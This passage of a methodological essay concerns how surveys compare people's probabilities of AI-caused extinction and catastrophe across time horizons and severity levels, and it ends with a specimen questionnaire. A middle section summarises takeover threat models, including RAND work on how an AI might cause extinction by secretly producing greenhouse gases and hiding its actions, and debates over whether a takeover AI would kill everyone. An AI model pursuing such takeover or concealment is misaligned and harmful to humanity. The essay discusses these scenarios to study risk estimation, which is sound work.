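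If the estimates didn't change, that would not prove they were forecasts. Schubert and colleagues showed that the description changes which difference people call greater, but they didn't show that it increases dread. The description might also make people hopeful, and hope could lower their estimates as much as dread raises them. Researchers would need to ask people how they felt as well as what they thought would happen.

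No published study appears to have run this test. The experiment about the city of one million came close, because participants estimated the chance of extinction at the end. Coleman and colleagues don't report in the main text whether thinking about the city changed that estimate, but their data are public, so others could check. The city comparison would still be a weaker test, since it highlights how many people extinction would kill rather than the future it would prevent.

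Another of their experiments did lower the estimates, although they had designed it to change priorities. Some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate an event's probability and the size of its consequences separately and then multiply them. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among those without training. Perhaps the untrained participants gave extinction a higher probability because it would be so bad, and the training taught them to judge the two separately. But the training also included examples of unlikely disasters, such as a volcanic eruption, which may have lowered participants' estimates regardless of how bad they thought extinction would be.

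## Working out how far the answers ought to differ

How far apart a person's two probabilities should be depends on when they expect AI to be dangerous and how they think a disaster would unfold. We can calculate the two probabilities those beliefs imply and compare them with the ones the person gave to see whether those are too close together.

### A steady risk

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate stays at the same level h, the chance of the event within T years is

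P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

Here exp(−hT), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT, is the chance of getting through all T years safely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on regulating AI companies, gives an example in months. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The result is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe that happens in March can't happen for the first time in June. Over ten years, the same monthly hazard gives a 70% chance.

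We can also convert a ten-year answer to a hundred-year answer without working out h, by multiplying chances of survival as in the Assad example. An answer of 5% for ten years implies a 95% chance of surviving each decade. The chance of surviving all ten decades is then about 60%, so the chance of catastrophe within the century is about 40%.

In this case the century answer is eight times the ten-year answer, but that multiple shrinks as the risk grows, because no probability can exceed 100%. If the risk is the same every year, a ten-year risk of 0.1% implies a century risk of 1%, which is ten times as much. A ten-year risk of 20% implies a century risk of 89%, and 50% implies 99.9%, which is only twice as much. The ratio between the two answers should therefore be smaller for a very worried person than for someone who thinks the risk is tiny, even if both reason perfectly.

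### One dangerous transition

Many people who worry about AI think of the danger more as a single moment than as a steady risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes the difference using two of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms. *State risks* build up for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of an asteroid strike does, while *step risks* come with a particular event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field, as a step risk, so the total risk jumps when superintelligence arrives and then stops rising. It stops because either the catastrophe has happened or people have a superintelligence that shares their goals and can prevent later catastrophes.

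Suppose a person thinks this transition has an 80% chance of coming within ten years and a 15% chance of coming later in the century. They also think it carries a 10% risk of extinction whenever it comes, and that AI poses no other risk of extinction. Their answers should be

- within ten years: 80% × 10% = 8%
- within a century: 8% + (15% × 10%) = 9.5%

If the risk were constant over time, an 8% risk over ten years would imply a 57% risk over a century. This person's estimate of 9.5% for the century is less than a fifth of that, but it exactly matches their beliefs.

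The two answers are close because of when the transition is expected, since the level of danger cancels out of their ratio. If the transition carried a 50% risk, the answers would be 40% and 47.5%, in the same ratio as before. If the risk stayed at 10% but the transition had only a 10% chance of coming within ten years and a 60% chance of coming later, the answers would be 1% and 7%. Two people can therefore agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence is and still give very different pairs of answers, if one expects it soon and the other expects it in the 2060s.

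The answers get even closer if a later transition would be safer. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on making AI share human goals would lower that risk by about one percentage point. On those figures, a transition in 2030 would carry a 42% risk and one in 2060 a 12% risk. With the same 80% and 15% chances of an early and a late transition, the answers would be 34% and 35%. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, but someone who shares his general view has good reason to give almost the same answer to both questions.

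All of this assumes the risk ends once the transition is over. Gan distinguishes the step hazard of training a stronger model from the state hazard of having a powerful model in use, which recurs every month because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. If even a small state hazard persisted, the century answer would have to be much higher. In the first example, adding a 0.2% risk in each of the last ninety years would raise it from 9.5% to about 24%. Someone who gives nearly equal answers for a decade and a century therefore needs a view on what happens after superintelligence arrives, as well as on when it arrives.

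When risk is concentrated in a short period, a small change in the deadline can also matter more than a large one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period of very fast AI progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and puts three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − exp(−1.39) is 75%. The quarter that comes before the last three months is 0.35, which gives a 29% chance. Someone who accepts this model should therefore answer 29% if the deadline is three months before the end of the period and 75% if it is at the end. They might reasonably add very little for the rest of the century. A survey with only ten-year and hundred-year questions could therefore get flat answers from someone whose estimates are extremely sensitive to time.

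### Growing risks and unknown risks

Risk could also grow over time. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 model of a world economy run by AI, faster growth raises the hazard rate for extinction unless people act to reduce it. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard rate rises by the same amount every year. The cumulative hazard then grows with the square of time, so it is a hundred times as large over a century as over the first decade, compared with ten times at a steady rate. A person who believed this and gave a 5% risk for ten years would have to give 99% for a century. Even 0.5% for ten years would imply 39% for a century. In another version, the hazard rate levels off at a maximum, and from then on the risk builds up as it would at a steady rate.

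Many people will have no firm idea of the hazard rate, and that doubt alone brings the answers closer together. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, with a 50% risk of extinction in every decade, and a 90% chance that it poses no such risk. Their answer is 5% for ten years but only about 10% for a century, because extinction within a hundred years is nearly certain if AI is dangerous, and the extra ninety years add no risk if it isn't. Each decade without extinction would make this person more confident that AI poses no such risk.

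Less extreme doubt has a smaller effect. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review of how people value delayed rewards, describes a result by Sozou about rewards that may be lost during the wait. If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, the chance of survival has to be averaged over the possible rates. For one distribution in which low rates are more likely than high ones, the average chance of surviving for time T is 1/(1 + kT), where k is the mean rate. Over long periods, this falls more slowly than exp(−kT), the chance of survival if the rate is known to be k. If the risk over ten years is 5%, the risk over a century is therefore 34%, instead of the 40% implied by a known constant rate.

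The following table gives the century answer that goes with 5% for ten years under each of these beliefs.

| What the person believes about the risk | Ten years | A century |
|---|---|---|
| It comes with one transition, 80% likely within ten years and 15% likely later | 5% | 6% |
| There is a 10% chance that it is 50% per decade, and otherwise there is none | 5% | 10% |
| It is steady but of unknown size, with Sozou's spread of possible rates | 5% | 34% |
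| It is steady and of known size | 5% | 40% |
| Its hazard rate starts at zero and rises by the same amount every year | 5% | 99% |

### From a catastrophe to extinction

Changing the severity level calls for a different calculation. Let C be an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by some date, and let E be human extinction from AI by the same date. Extinction cannot happen without the catastrophe, so

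P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C)

Dividing both sides by P(C) gives

P(E) / P(C) = P(E given C)

Dividing a person's answer for extinction by their answer for catastrophe gives the chance they assign to a disaster killing everyone, given that it kills more than a tenth of humanity. A person who says 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction thinks one such disaster in five would leave nobody alive.

The comparison works only if the two questions have the same deadline and the same cause. The deadline matters because extinction could come years after the catastrophe that begins it. If an AI system killed half of humanity in 2099 and the rest in 2105, the catastrophe would have happened by 2100 but the extinction would not. A person who expects disasters to unfold slowly should therefore give answers that are further apart for an early deadline than for a late one.

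AI could also cause more than one kind of disaster, and the overall ratio depends on how likely each kind is. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of taking over the world, and thinks a takeover would have a 90% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise kill more than a tenth of humanity. They also see a 1% chance of some other AI disaster, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Assuming at most one of these disasters happens, the chance of extinction is 9% and the chance of the catastrophe is 11%, so the ratio is 82%.

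If the chances are swapped, so that takeover has a 1% chance and the other disasters have a 10% chance, the answers become 0.9% and 11%, and the ratio falls to 8%. The ratio falls even though the person's view of what a takeover would do hasn't changed. People who take "AI catastrophe" to mean only takeover will tend to give close answers, while those who worry mostly about misuse will tend to give answers that are far apart.

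### Why an AI takeover might leave no survivors

The argument for a high ratio is that a hostile or indifferent AI would have reasons to kill everyone. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would cause extinction, gives two in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI that cares nothing for people would take the energy and materials they need to live, including sunlight. Survivors would also be a threat, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all well enough to prevent this. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an article on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" than that it spares some people.

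In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin reaches a less extreme view for different reasons, arguing that disasters of middling size are unlikely. People who saw an AI destroying their environment would fight back, so either they would stop it early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill something like a third or a half of the passengers.

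Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny number of people surviving in something like a zoo, at 29%. He gives 8% to superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. If we count the zoo as extinction, his probability that more than a tenth of people die must lie between 29% and 37%, depending on how much of the 8% involves deaths above that level. His probability of extinction is then at least 78% of his probability that more than a tenth die. His survey answers for the two outcomes could therefore differ little, even though he has thought about the distinction in some detail.

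The comparison with airliners is weaker than the rest of his case. Passengers on a plane all suffer the same crash, while people are spread across continents and remote islands that the same attack might not reach. His point about armies and hospitals has a similar problem, because their collapse could kill most people in cities without killing everyone elsewhere.

### Why some people would probably survive

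Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that the team assumed the AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. They concluded that even launching every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. Using several pathogens together could bring the death rate close to 100%, but the AI would still have to find and kill the people in hiding.

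The team did find possible routes to extinction. One was secretly producing a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, which could make the planet uninhabitable. But an AI would need to meet four conditions. It would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help and conceal its actions, and then keep operating without human support. An AI that failed to meet any one of these would not cause extinction, although it might kill billions of people. Vermeer gives no probability, and his argument applies mainly to AI that is not far beyond human abilities. Soares's superintelligence might not aim for extinction, but it would meet the other three conditions almost by definition, and Soares thinks extinction would follow even without that aim.

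Disasters may also stop short of extinction because they serve as warnings. An AI that tried to seize power too early might kill a tenth of humanity and lose, after which governments could shut down similar systems. People who misuse AI would often have reasons to avoid extinction too, since a government or armed group that uses it to win a war usually wants its own side to live. Both possibilities raise the chance of the catastrophe but add little to the chance of extinction.

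An AI that took over might still spare people if it cared about them slightly. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a weak reason to keep people alive, perhaps because aliens or other AIs would give it something in return. Allowing for ways that weak reasons could fail, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. After adding the chances that the AI wants people dead or kills them while taking power, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover. He expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average.

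We can work out roughly what this means for the two survey answers. In the 75% of takeovers that don't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects an average of 35% of people to die. For the average to be that high, deaths must exceed 10% in at least 28% of those cases, even if nearly everyone dies in each of them. Between about 46% and 100% of all takeovers would then kill more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction would be between 25% and 55% as likely as the catastrophe. Other kinds of AI disaster would lower the ratio further. (Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, so a survey question with an earlier deadline would lower it too.)

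The disagreement with Soares is mostly about whether an AI would care about people even a little. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human goals fully. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, replied to his post that this is too confident. He argued that people already spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things they mostly don't care about, and that an AI's preferences might be just as messy. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than 99%. He still didn't think people would be safe, because AI systems at war with each other might seize resources that humans need, and a weak AI might have to kill many people to win.

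Nobody can settle this dispute with data today, but a survey researcher only needs to know that informed people's views imply ratios from well below a half to nearly 100%. A respondent who shares Soares's view should give extinction nearly the same probability as the catastrophe, while one who shares Greenblatt's should give extinction a clearly lower probability.

### Asking for the belief behind the numbers

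Since close answers commit a person to a belief about timing or escalation, the researcher can ask for that belief and check whether it reproduces the numbers. The most direct question about timing is: "If AI has not caused human extinction within ten years, what is the chance that it does so in the following ninety?" Writing P(10) and P(100) for the person's two answers, a consistent reply is

(P(100) − P(10)) / (1 − P(10))

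If someone answers 8% for the shorter horizon and 9.5% for the longer one, the implied chance of a disaster in the added years, given none before then, is 1.5 divided by 92, or 1.6%. If the person is asked for that chance directly and says 20%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. For severity, the researcher can ask, "Out of 100 AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, how many kill everyone?" The reply, as a share of 100, should match the person's probability of extinction divided by their probability of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

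A respondent who is good at arithmetic could work out which reply is consistent with the numbers they have just given. This is harder if the researcher asks about the parts of the estimate separately, such as when a dangerous transition will come and how likely it is to cause extinction. The table below illustrates this with two imaginary respondents, Ana and Ben, who give the same answers to the main questions.

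| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction within ten years | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction within a century | 22% | 22% |
| Chance that the transition comes within ten years | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that it comes later in the century | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of extinction if it comes within ten years | 25% | 25% |
| Risk of extinction if it comes later | 20% | 25% |
| Ten-year answer that these beliefs give | 20% | 7.5% |
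| Century answer that these beliefs give | 22% | 20% |

Ana passes because both of her answers follow exactly from her beliefs. The two numbers are close because she expects the transition soon and thinks a later one would be a little safer. One can disagree with her about when superintelligence will arrive and still find her answers consistent. Real respondents will rarely be so precise, so a researcher should accept small differences.

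Ben fails because his beliefs imply only a 7.5% risk over ten years and he said 20%, although they come near his century answer. He might reply that AI could also cause extinction without any such transition, which could explain the missing 12.5 percentage points in the first decade. But that extra risk would also count towards the century and raise that figure to about 30%. He therefore has to change his ten-year answer, his century answer or his view of the timing.

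Levin's published figures would pass a similar check on severity, because he says how much probability he gives to disasters of intermediate size and why it is so small. Someone would fail the check if they gave 20% to both the catastrophe and extinction, then said that 40 out of 100 such catastrophes would kill everyone. If the 20% for the catastrophe is right, their figure for extinction should be 8%.

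A fixed pass mark, such as requiring the century answer to be at least five times the ten-year answer, would be simpler but would misjudge some answers. It would fail Ana, whose answers follow from her beliefs. It would pass someone who shared her view of the timing but answered 3% and 20%, which are too far apart because on that view the second number should be only slightly higher than the first. It would also fail anyone who assumed a steady rate and gave a ten-year answer of 20% or more, because their century answer would have to be at least 100%.

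A pass mark for severity would have the same fault. Suppose a researcher required the probability of extinction to be no more than half that of the catastrophe. Soares would fail because of his beliefs about an AI's motives, while someone who had never thought about motives could pass by answering 10% for the catastrophe and 5% for extinction.

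## Designing the survey comparison

To check whether a person's answers reflect their beliefs, a survey must ask them two nested questions. Small faults in wording, order or format can spoil the comparison. Some make careful people's estimates look unresponsive, while others make people seem to have considered the deadline when they ignored it.

### Making the events truly nested

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked nearly half of them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Comparing their answers with the probability that AI kills more than 10% of people would not properly test whether estimates respond to severity, because AI could take power permanently without killing anyone. Suppose a person gives 2% to extinction,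 10% to disempowerment without mass death, and 4% to a disaster that kills more than 10% of people but causes neither extinction nor disempowerment. They should answer 12% to the first question and 6% to the second. These answers are consistent, even though the outcome that sounds more severe gets the higher probability.

AI Impacts, which organized the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it wanted to include outcomes that effectively end humanity, but as a result it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A test of severity should therefore use extinction alone as the narrower event.

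An "or" in the definition of the wider event is less of a problem, because the narrower event can still be nested in it. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study of 24 kinds of AI risk in which experts judged the chance of catastrophic outcomes, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Extinction is nested in that event because it would kill more than a million people. But dividing the estimate for extinction by the estimate for catastrophe wouldn't show how often a deadly disaster kills everyone, since a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as catastrophic.

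A survey question about a death toll must specify the period over which deaths are counted, as well as a deadline. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die every year, so even without a disaster, over a tenth of the people alive today will be dead in about 15 years. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) therefore counts an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. Forecasters gave probabilities for catastrophes from any cause and for those caused by AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. An AI catastrophe by 2030 would also count as an AI catastrophe by 2050 and as a catastrophe from any cause by 2030.

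Both versions of the question should specify the same cause unless the researcher wants to vary the cause. If the wider question doesn't specify AI, people will include nuclear war and pandemics in their estimates, and the answers to the two versions will differ for reasons unrelated to severity. The wording should also make clear whether a disease that terrorists design with AI counts as caused by AI.

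Even then, some people will take "more than 10% of people" to mean more than 10% but not everyone, or "within a century" to mean later in the century. The wider question should therefore explicitly include the narrower event. This also covers the case in which AI causes extinction by making everyone sterile, without killing anybody. AI Impacts looked for misreadings by having test respondents talk aloud as they took the survey, which would work here too.

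The two versions should differ in only one respect. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to a gap in the answers. For example, the audience at a Harvard event in 2026 answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend, the new question added the word "unimpeded", people picked from listed ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

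### Asking different people or the same people

A *between-subject test* randomly assigns each person one version of the question, while a *within-subject test* gives each person both. The Assad experiment was between-subject, so it showed how people answer when nothing prompts them to compare two periods, but not whether any one forecaster was inconsistent. A within-subject test gives a ratio for each person, but the second question also alerts people to the difference, and they may adjust their answers to make them consistent.

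Psychologists call these two situations *separate evaluation* and *joint evaluation*. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang asked students to imagine trying to sell a book of their own poems and to rate, on a nine-point scale, how happy they would be. One group rated four levels of sales together, while each of the other groups rated only one.

| Copies sold | Average happiness when students compared all four levels | Average happiness when students saw only this level |
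|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Hsee and Zhang's explanation is that people who see a single quantity can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. For example, selling 80 copies seems fine until people compare it with selling 240. Similarly, a person who sees only "by the end of 2036" may register that the question is about the future but hardly consider how long ten years is. Their answer would then be close to the one they would have given for a century, whether or not they felt any dread. This effect might be smaller for probabilities because, unlike happiness, they have fixed end points.

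Joint evaluation has a different weakness, which is that people's answers can move sensibly from an arbitrary starting point. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), played an unpleasant noise to 132 people, mostly students, and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Beforehand, one group had considered whether they would accept 10 cents to hear it again, and another group had considered 50 cents. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. But everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the ratios between a person's own prices were much the same in both groups. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*.

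A respondent could do the same with AI. Suppose someone gives 30% as the chance of extinction within a century, either because they saw that number in a headline or because it matches how alarmed they feel. When they are then asked about ten years, they realize the answer must be lower and say 12%. A forecaster might give answers in the same ratio, but neither of these numbers comes from any view about AI. A within-subject test can therefore make estimates that come from worry look responsive to time horizon.

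The noise experiments measured prices, but Ariely and colleagues note that anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later answer, also affects factual estimates. It could well set the level of probability estimates too. To check, researchers could first ask some respondents whether the chance of extinction is above or below a randomly chosen figure. If that figure changed the level of people's answers but not the ratios between them, the answers would be coherently arbitrary.

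### Using both tests at once

Order matters as well. In another of their experiments, Ariely and colleagues played longer noises to 90 students. Some priced a 100-second noise first and a 600-second noise last, and the others did the reverse. Their average prices were:

| | 100 seconds | 600 seconds | Price of the longer noise divided by price of the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise priced first | $3.78 | $5.16 | 1.4 |
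| Noise priced last | $2.01 | $7.15 | 3.6 |

Students who had nothing to compare the noise with asked for only 1.4 times as much money to hear it for six times as long. By the last question, the ratio had risen to 3.6. Neither ratio is the true one, but a researcher would conclude from the first alone, and not from the second, that the students were insensitive to duration.

A survey about AI should therefore combine the two tests. Each person answers one randomly chosen version, then some unrelated questions, then the other versions, and the researcher records the order. The first answers give a between-subject test that the later questions can't have influenced. Each person's full set of answers gives a ratio, and comparing the ratios across orders shows how much they depend on which version came first.

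If people's first answers are about the same across versions but their later answers differ, they probably overlooked the deadline or the death toll until a second question drew attention to it. Answers that stay the same when people can compare the versions are more likely to reflect a belief about timing or escalation, or a number the person is unwilling to change.

### Choosing a format for the answers

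Both versions must ask for probabilities in the same format, because the public's estimates of extinction have been far lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 500, than when they asked for percentages. Percentages are easier to compare with earlier surveys, but people may assume they have to give whole numbers. Someone whose real estimates are 0.6% for ten years and 1.4% for a century would then enter 1% twice. AI Impacts discusses a related worry, that people say 5% when they mean something tiny, and replies that such people would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That reasonably defends a median of 5%, but it doesn't solve the rounding problem for answers near zero. The instructions should say that decimals are allowed, without giving an example that could anchor people's answers.

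A researcher can fix the date and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a date, and the choice strongly affects the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimated time to a 50% chance was 34 years among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, and 17 years among those who gave dates for fixed probabilities.

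Asking for probabilities by fixed dates is also better than asking for dates at fixed probabilities when the event may never happen. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers when AI would be able to feel and perceive. Researchers given fixed dates put the median probability for 2100 at 70%, while those given fixed probabilities put the median date for a 90% chance at 2100. The second group could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made that group's dates too early. Asked separately, the researchers gave an average probability of 29% that AI would never have such experiences. Someone who holds that view can't name a date by which the chance reaches 90%. With extinction, the problem would affect most respondents, since a person who puts the total risk from AI at 8% can't name a year by which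 it reaches 10%.

Respondents should also type a number instead of choosing from a list. If one of the listed ranges is 5% to 10%, a person whose estimate rises from 6% to 9% picks the same range twice. Verbal answers such as "somewhat likely" are even less precise. YouGov used such answers in a 2023 poll in which the same Americans judged how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. Researchers can count how many people changed their answer, but they can't calculate the ratio between any person's estimates or tell whether it was large enough.

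### Reporting more than the median

Many people round their answers to 5% or 10%, so the median can stay still while the answers around it move. Imagine that 100 people give these probabilities:

- for ten years, 45 people say 1%, 15 say 5% and 40 say 10%
- for a century, 25 people say 1%, 30 say 5% and 45 say 20%

The group's median is 5% both times, but its mean rises from 5.2% to 10.75%. Reporting only the medians would hide this increase. Researchers should publish the full distribution of answers, or at least the share of people who gave each common figure.

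The median can also change when most people's answers don't. Suppose three people say 1%, 5% and 20% for ten years and, in the same order, 10%, 5% and 20% for a century. The median doubles from 5% to 10%, although two of the three gave the same answer twice. Calculating the ratio between each person's two answers first, and then summarizing the ratios, avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise calculated ratios person by person when it worked out what share of each forecaster's total catastrophic risk came from AI.

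A convenient measure is the answer for the narrower event divided by the answer for the wider one. A ratio of 1 means equal answers, and anything above 1 means a reversal. People who answer 0% to the wider question have no ratio, so researchers should count them separately instead of dropping them. Small departures from 1 may be noise, because someone who says 10% today might say 8% to the same question tomorrow. Asking a few respondents the same question twice shows how much of this variation to expect.

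### How many people to ask

The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the answers to the extinction questions had standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points. If the standard deviation is σ and the true difference between the two means is d, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference where there is none at 5%. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is d. With a standard deviation of 23 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 330 people per group, and a 2-point difference about 2,070.

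The required sample size depends on what people believe. If they think the risk is steady, those who answer 5% for ten years should answer 40% for a century, and a few dozen people would be plenty to detect that difference. If they expect one dangerous transition soon, the century answer might be only 6%, and detecting that one-percentage-point difference would take about 8,300 people per group.

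Within-subject tests need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about 14.5 points instead of 23. About 66 people could then be enough to detect a 5-point difference, and about 415 to detect a 2-point one. These smaller samples are enough only for comparing each person's answers, so a combined survey still needs the larger numbers for its first question.

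### Showing that answers are flat

A survey may find no significant difference because it was too small, so that result doesn't show that the answers are flat, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. Hsee and Zhang, for example, called the students who each saw one level of sales "virtually equally happy" because the differences between groups of about 50 were not significant. But the averages rose from 7.14 to 7.86, and the rise might have been significant with larger groups.

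An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two sets of answers differ by enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule this out. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter in either direction. The answers count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside those limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

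Suppose the average answer for a century is 2 points above the average answer for ten years, the standard deviation is 23, and the researcher has decided that a difference of 5 points would matter. The conclusion depends on how many people answered the survey.

| People per group | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.4 to 8.4 | −3.4 to 7.4 | Undecided |
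| 400 | −1.2 to 5.2 | −0.7 to 4.7 | No clear difference, and any difference is below 5 points |
| 3,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 1.0 to 3.0 | A real difference, but below 5 points |

The difference is not significant in either of the first two surveys, but only the second supports the claim that the estimates are flat. If the true difference is zero, a survey needs about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point difference, and about 2,260 per group for a 2-point difference, according to Lakens' formula.

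The conclusion then depends on the limit. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose one. When theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the researchers have the resources to detect. That would be a poor choice here, because a team with less money could call answers flat despite larger differences between them. A better limit comes from the respondents' own beliefs about timing. If those beliefs imply that the century answer should be 8 points higher on average, the researcher might decide in advance to call the answers flat when the actual difference is below 4 points.

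A 5-point limit is reasonable when the average answer is about 15%, but if the averages were 2% and 6%, a threefold increase could count as no change. An average can also hide a split between people whose answers hardly change and people whose answers change a lot, so an equivalence test doesn't replace the individual ratios.

### A specimen questionnaire

This version is for a survey in early 2027. It varies both severity and time horizon.

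1. Everyone reads these instructions: "Please answer each question with a number from 0 to 100. You may use decimals. AI causes an event if the event would not have happened without something that AI systems did, whether or not people told them to do it."

2. Each person answers one of four questions, chosen at random:
   - A. "What is the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction at any time between now and the end of 2036? Extinction means that nobody is left alive."
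   - B. The same question, with 2126 in place of 2036.
   - C. "What is the percentage chance that AI causes a global catastrophe at any time between now and the end of 2036? A global catastrophe means that, within five years or less, AI kills more than 10% of the people who were alive at the start of that period. Human extinction caused by AI also counts."
   - D. The same question as C, with 2126 in place of 2036.

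3. Everyone answers ten forecasting questions about sport, elections and the weather.

4. Everyone answers the remaining three questions from step 2 in random order, one to a page, without seeing their earlier answers or being able to go back. A random tenth of respondents also answer their first question again.

5. Everyone answers questions about the beliefs behind their numbers:
   - "If AI has not caused human extinction by the end of 2036, what is the chance that it does so by the end of 2126?"
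   - "Imagine 100 global catastrophes caused by AI before the end of 2126. In how many would everyone be dead by that date?"
   - "What is the chance that someone builds AI much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field by the end of 2036? By the end of 2126?"
   - "If someone builds it by the end of 2036, what is the chance that it causes human extinction by the end of 2036? By the end of 2126?"
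   - "If someone first builds it between 2037 and 2126, what is the chance that it causes human extinction by the end of 2126?"
   - "What is the chance that less capable AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036? By the end of 2126?"

6. Everyone sees their answers to A, B, C and D together and reads: "You may change any of these. If two of them are equal or nearly equal, please explain why." The researcher keeps both the original and the revised answers.

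7. Everyone says what work they do and how much they had thought about the subject before. Any questions about worry also belong here, where they can't affect the probabilities.

Any outcome that counts under version A also counts under B and C, and any outcome that counts under B or C also counts under D, but neither B nor C contains the other. With 1,320 respondents, about 330 people would answer each version first. The researcher could also compare the two ten-year versions with the two century versions. With 660 people in each group, that comparison can detect an average difference of about 3.5 points.

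The belief questions come after the four main answers because asking them earlier would draw attention to timing and escalation. Step 6 comes after all the other probability questions because it openly invites people to compare their answers. The researcher can then check the reasons people give for equal answers against step 5.

### Common faults and how to spot them

A trial with 30 or 40 people who talk aloud as they answer will reveal several of these faults before the main survey, but others show up only in the results.

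| Fault | Sign of it | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The narrower event includes disempowerment | Many people rate it above the wider event, and their comments mention loss of control | Answers look flat or reversed |
| People think the catastrophe question excludes extinction | Reversals disappear when people see the definitions side by side | Answers look flat or reversed |
| Only the narrower question specifies AI as the cause | Comments on the wider question mention nuclear war or pandemics | Answers look too far apart |
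| Both versions appear on one page | Answers are much further apart than in the random groups that saw one version first | People look more sensitive than they were before the comparison |
| People think they must use whole numbers | Most equal pairs are 0% and 0% or 1% and 1% | Answers look flat among people who see little risk |
| The listed ranges are too wide | Most people choose the same range twice, but those who type a number give different answers | Answers look flat |
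| One version asks for percentages and the other for odds | The gap is huge and reverses when the formats are swapped | Answers can look flat, reversed or too far apart |
| The two versions go to different kinds of people | The groups also differ on unrelated questions | Differences can appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to wording |
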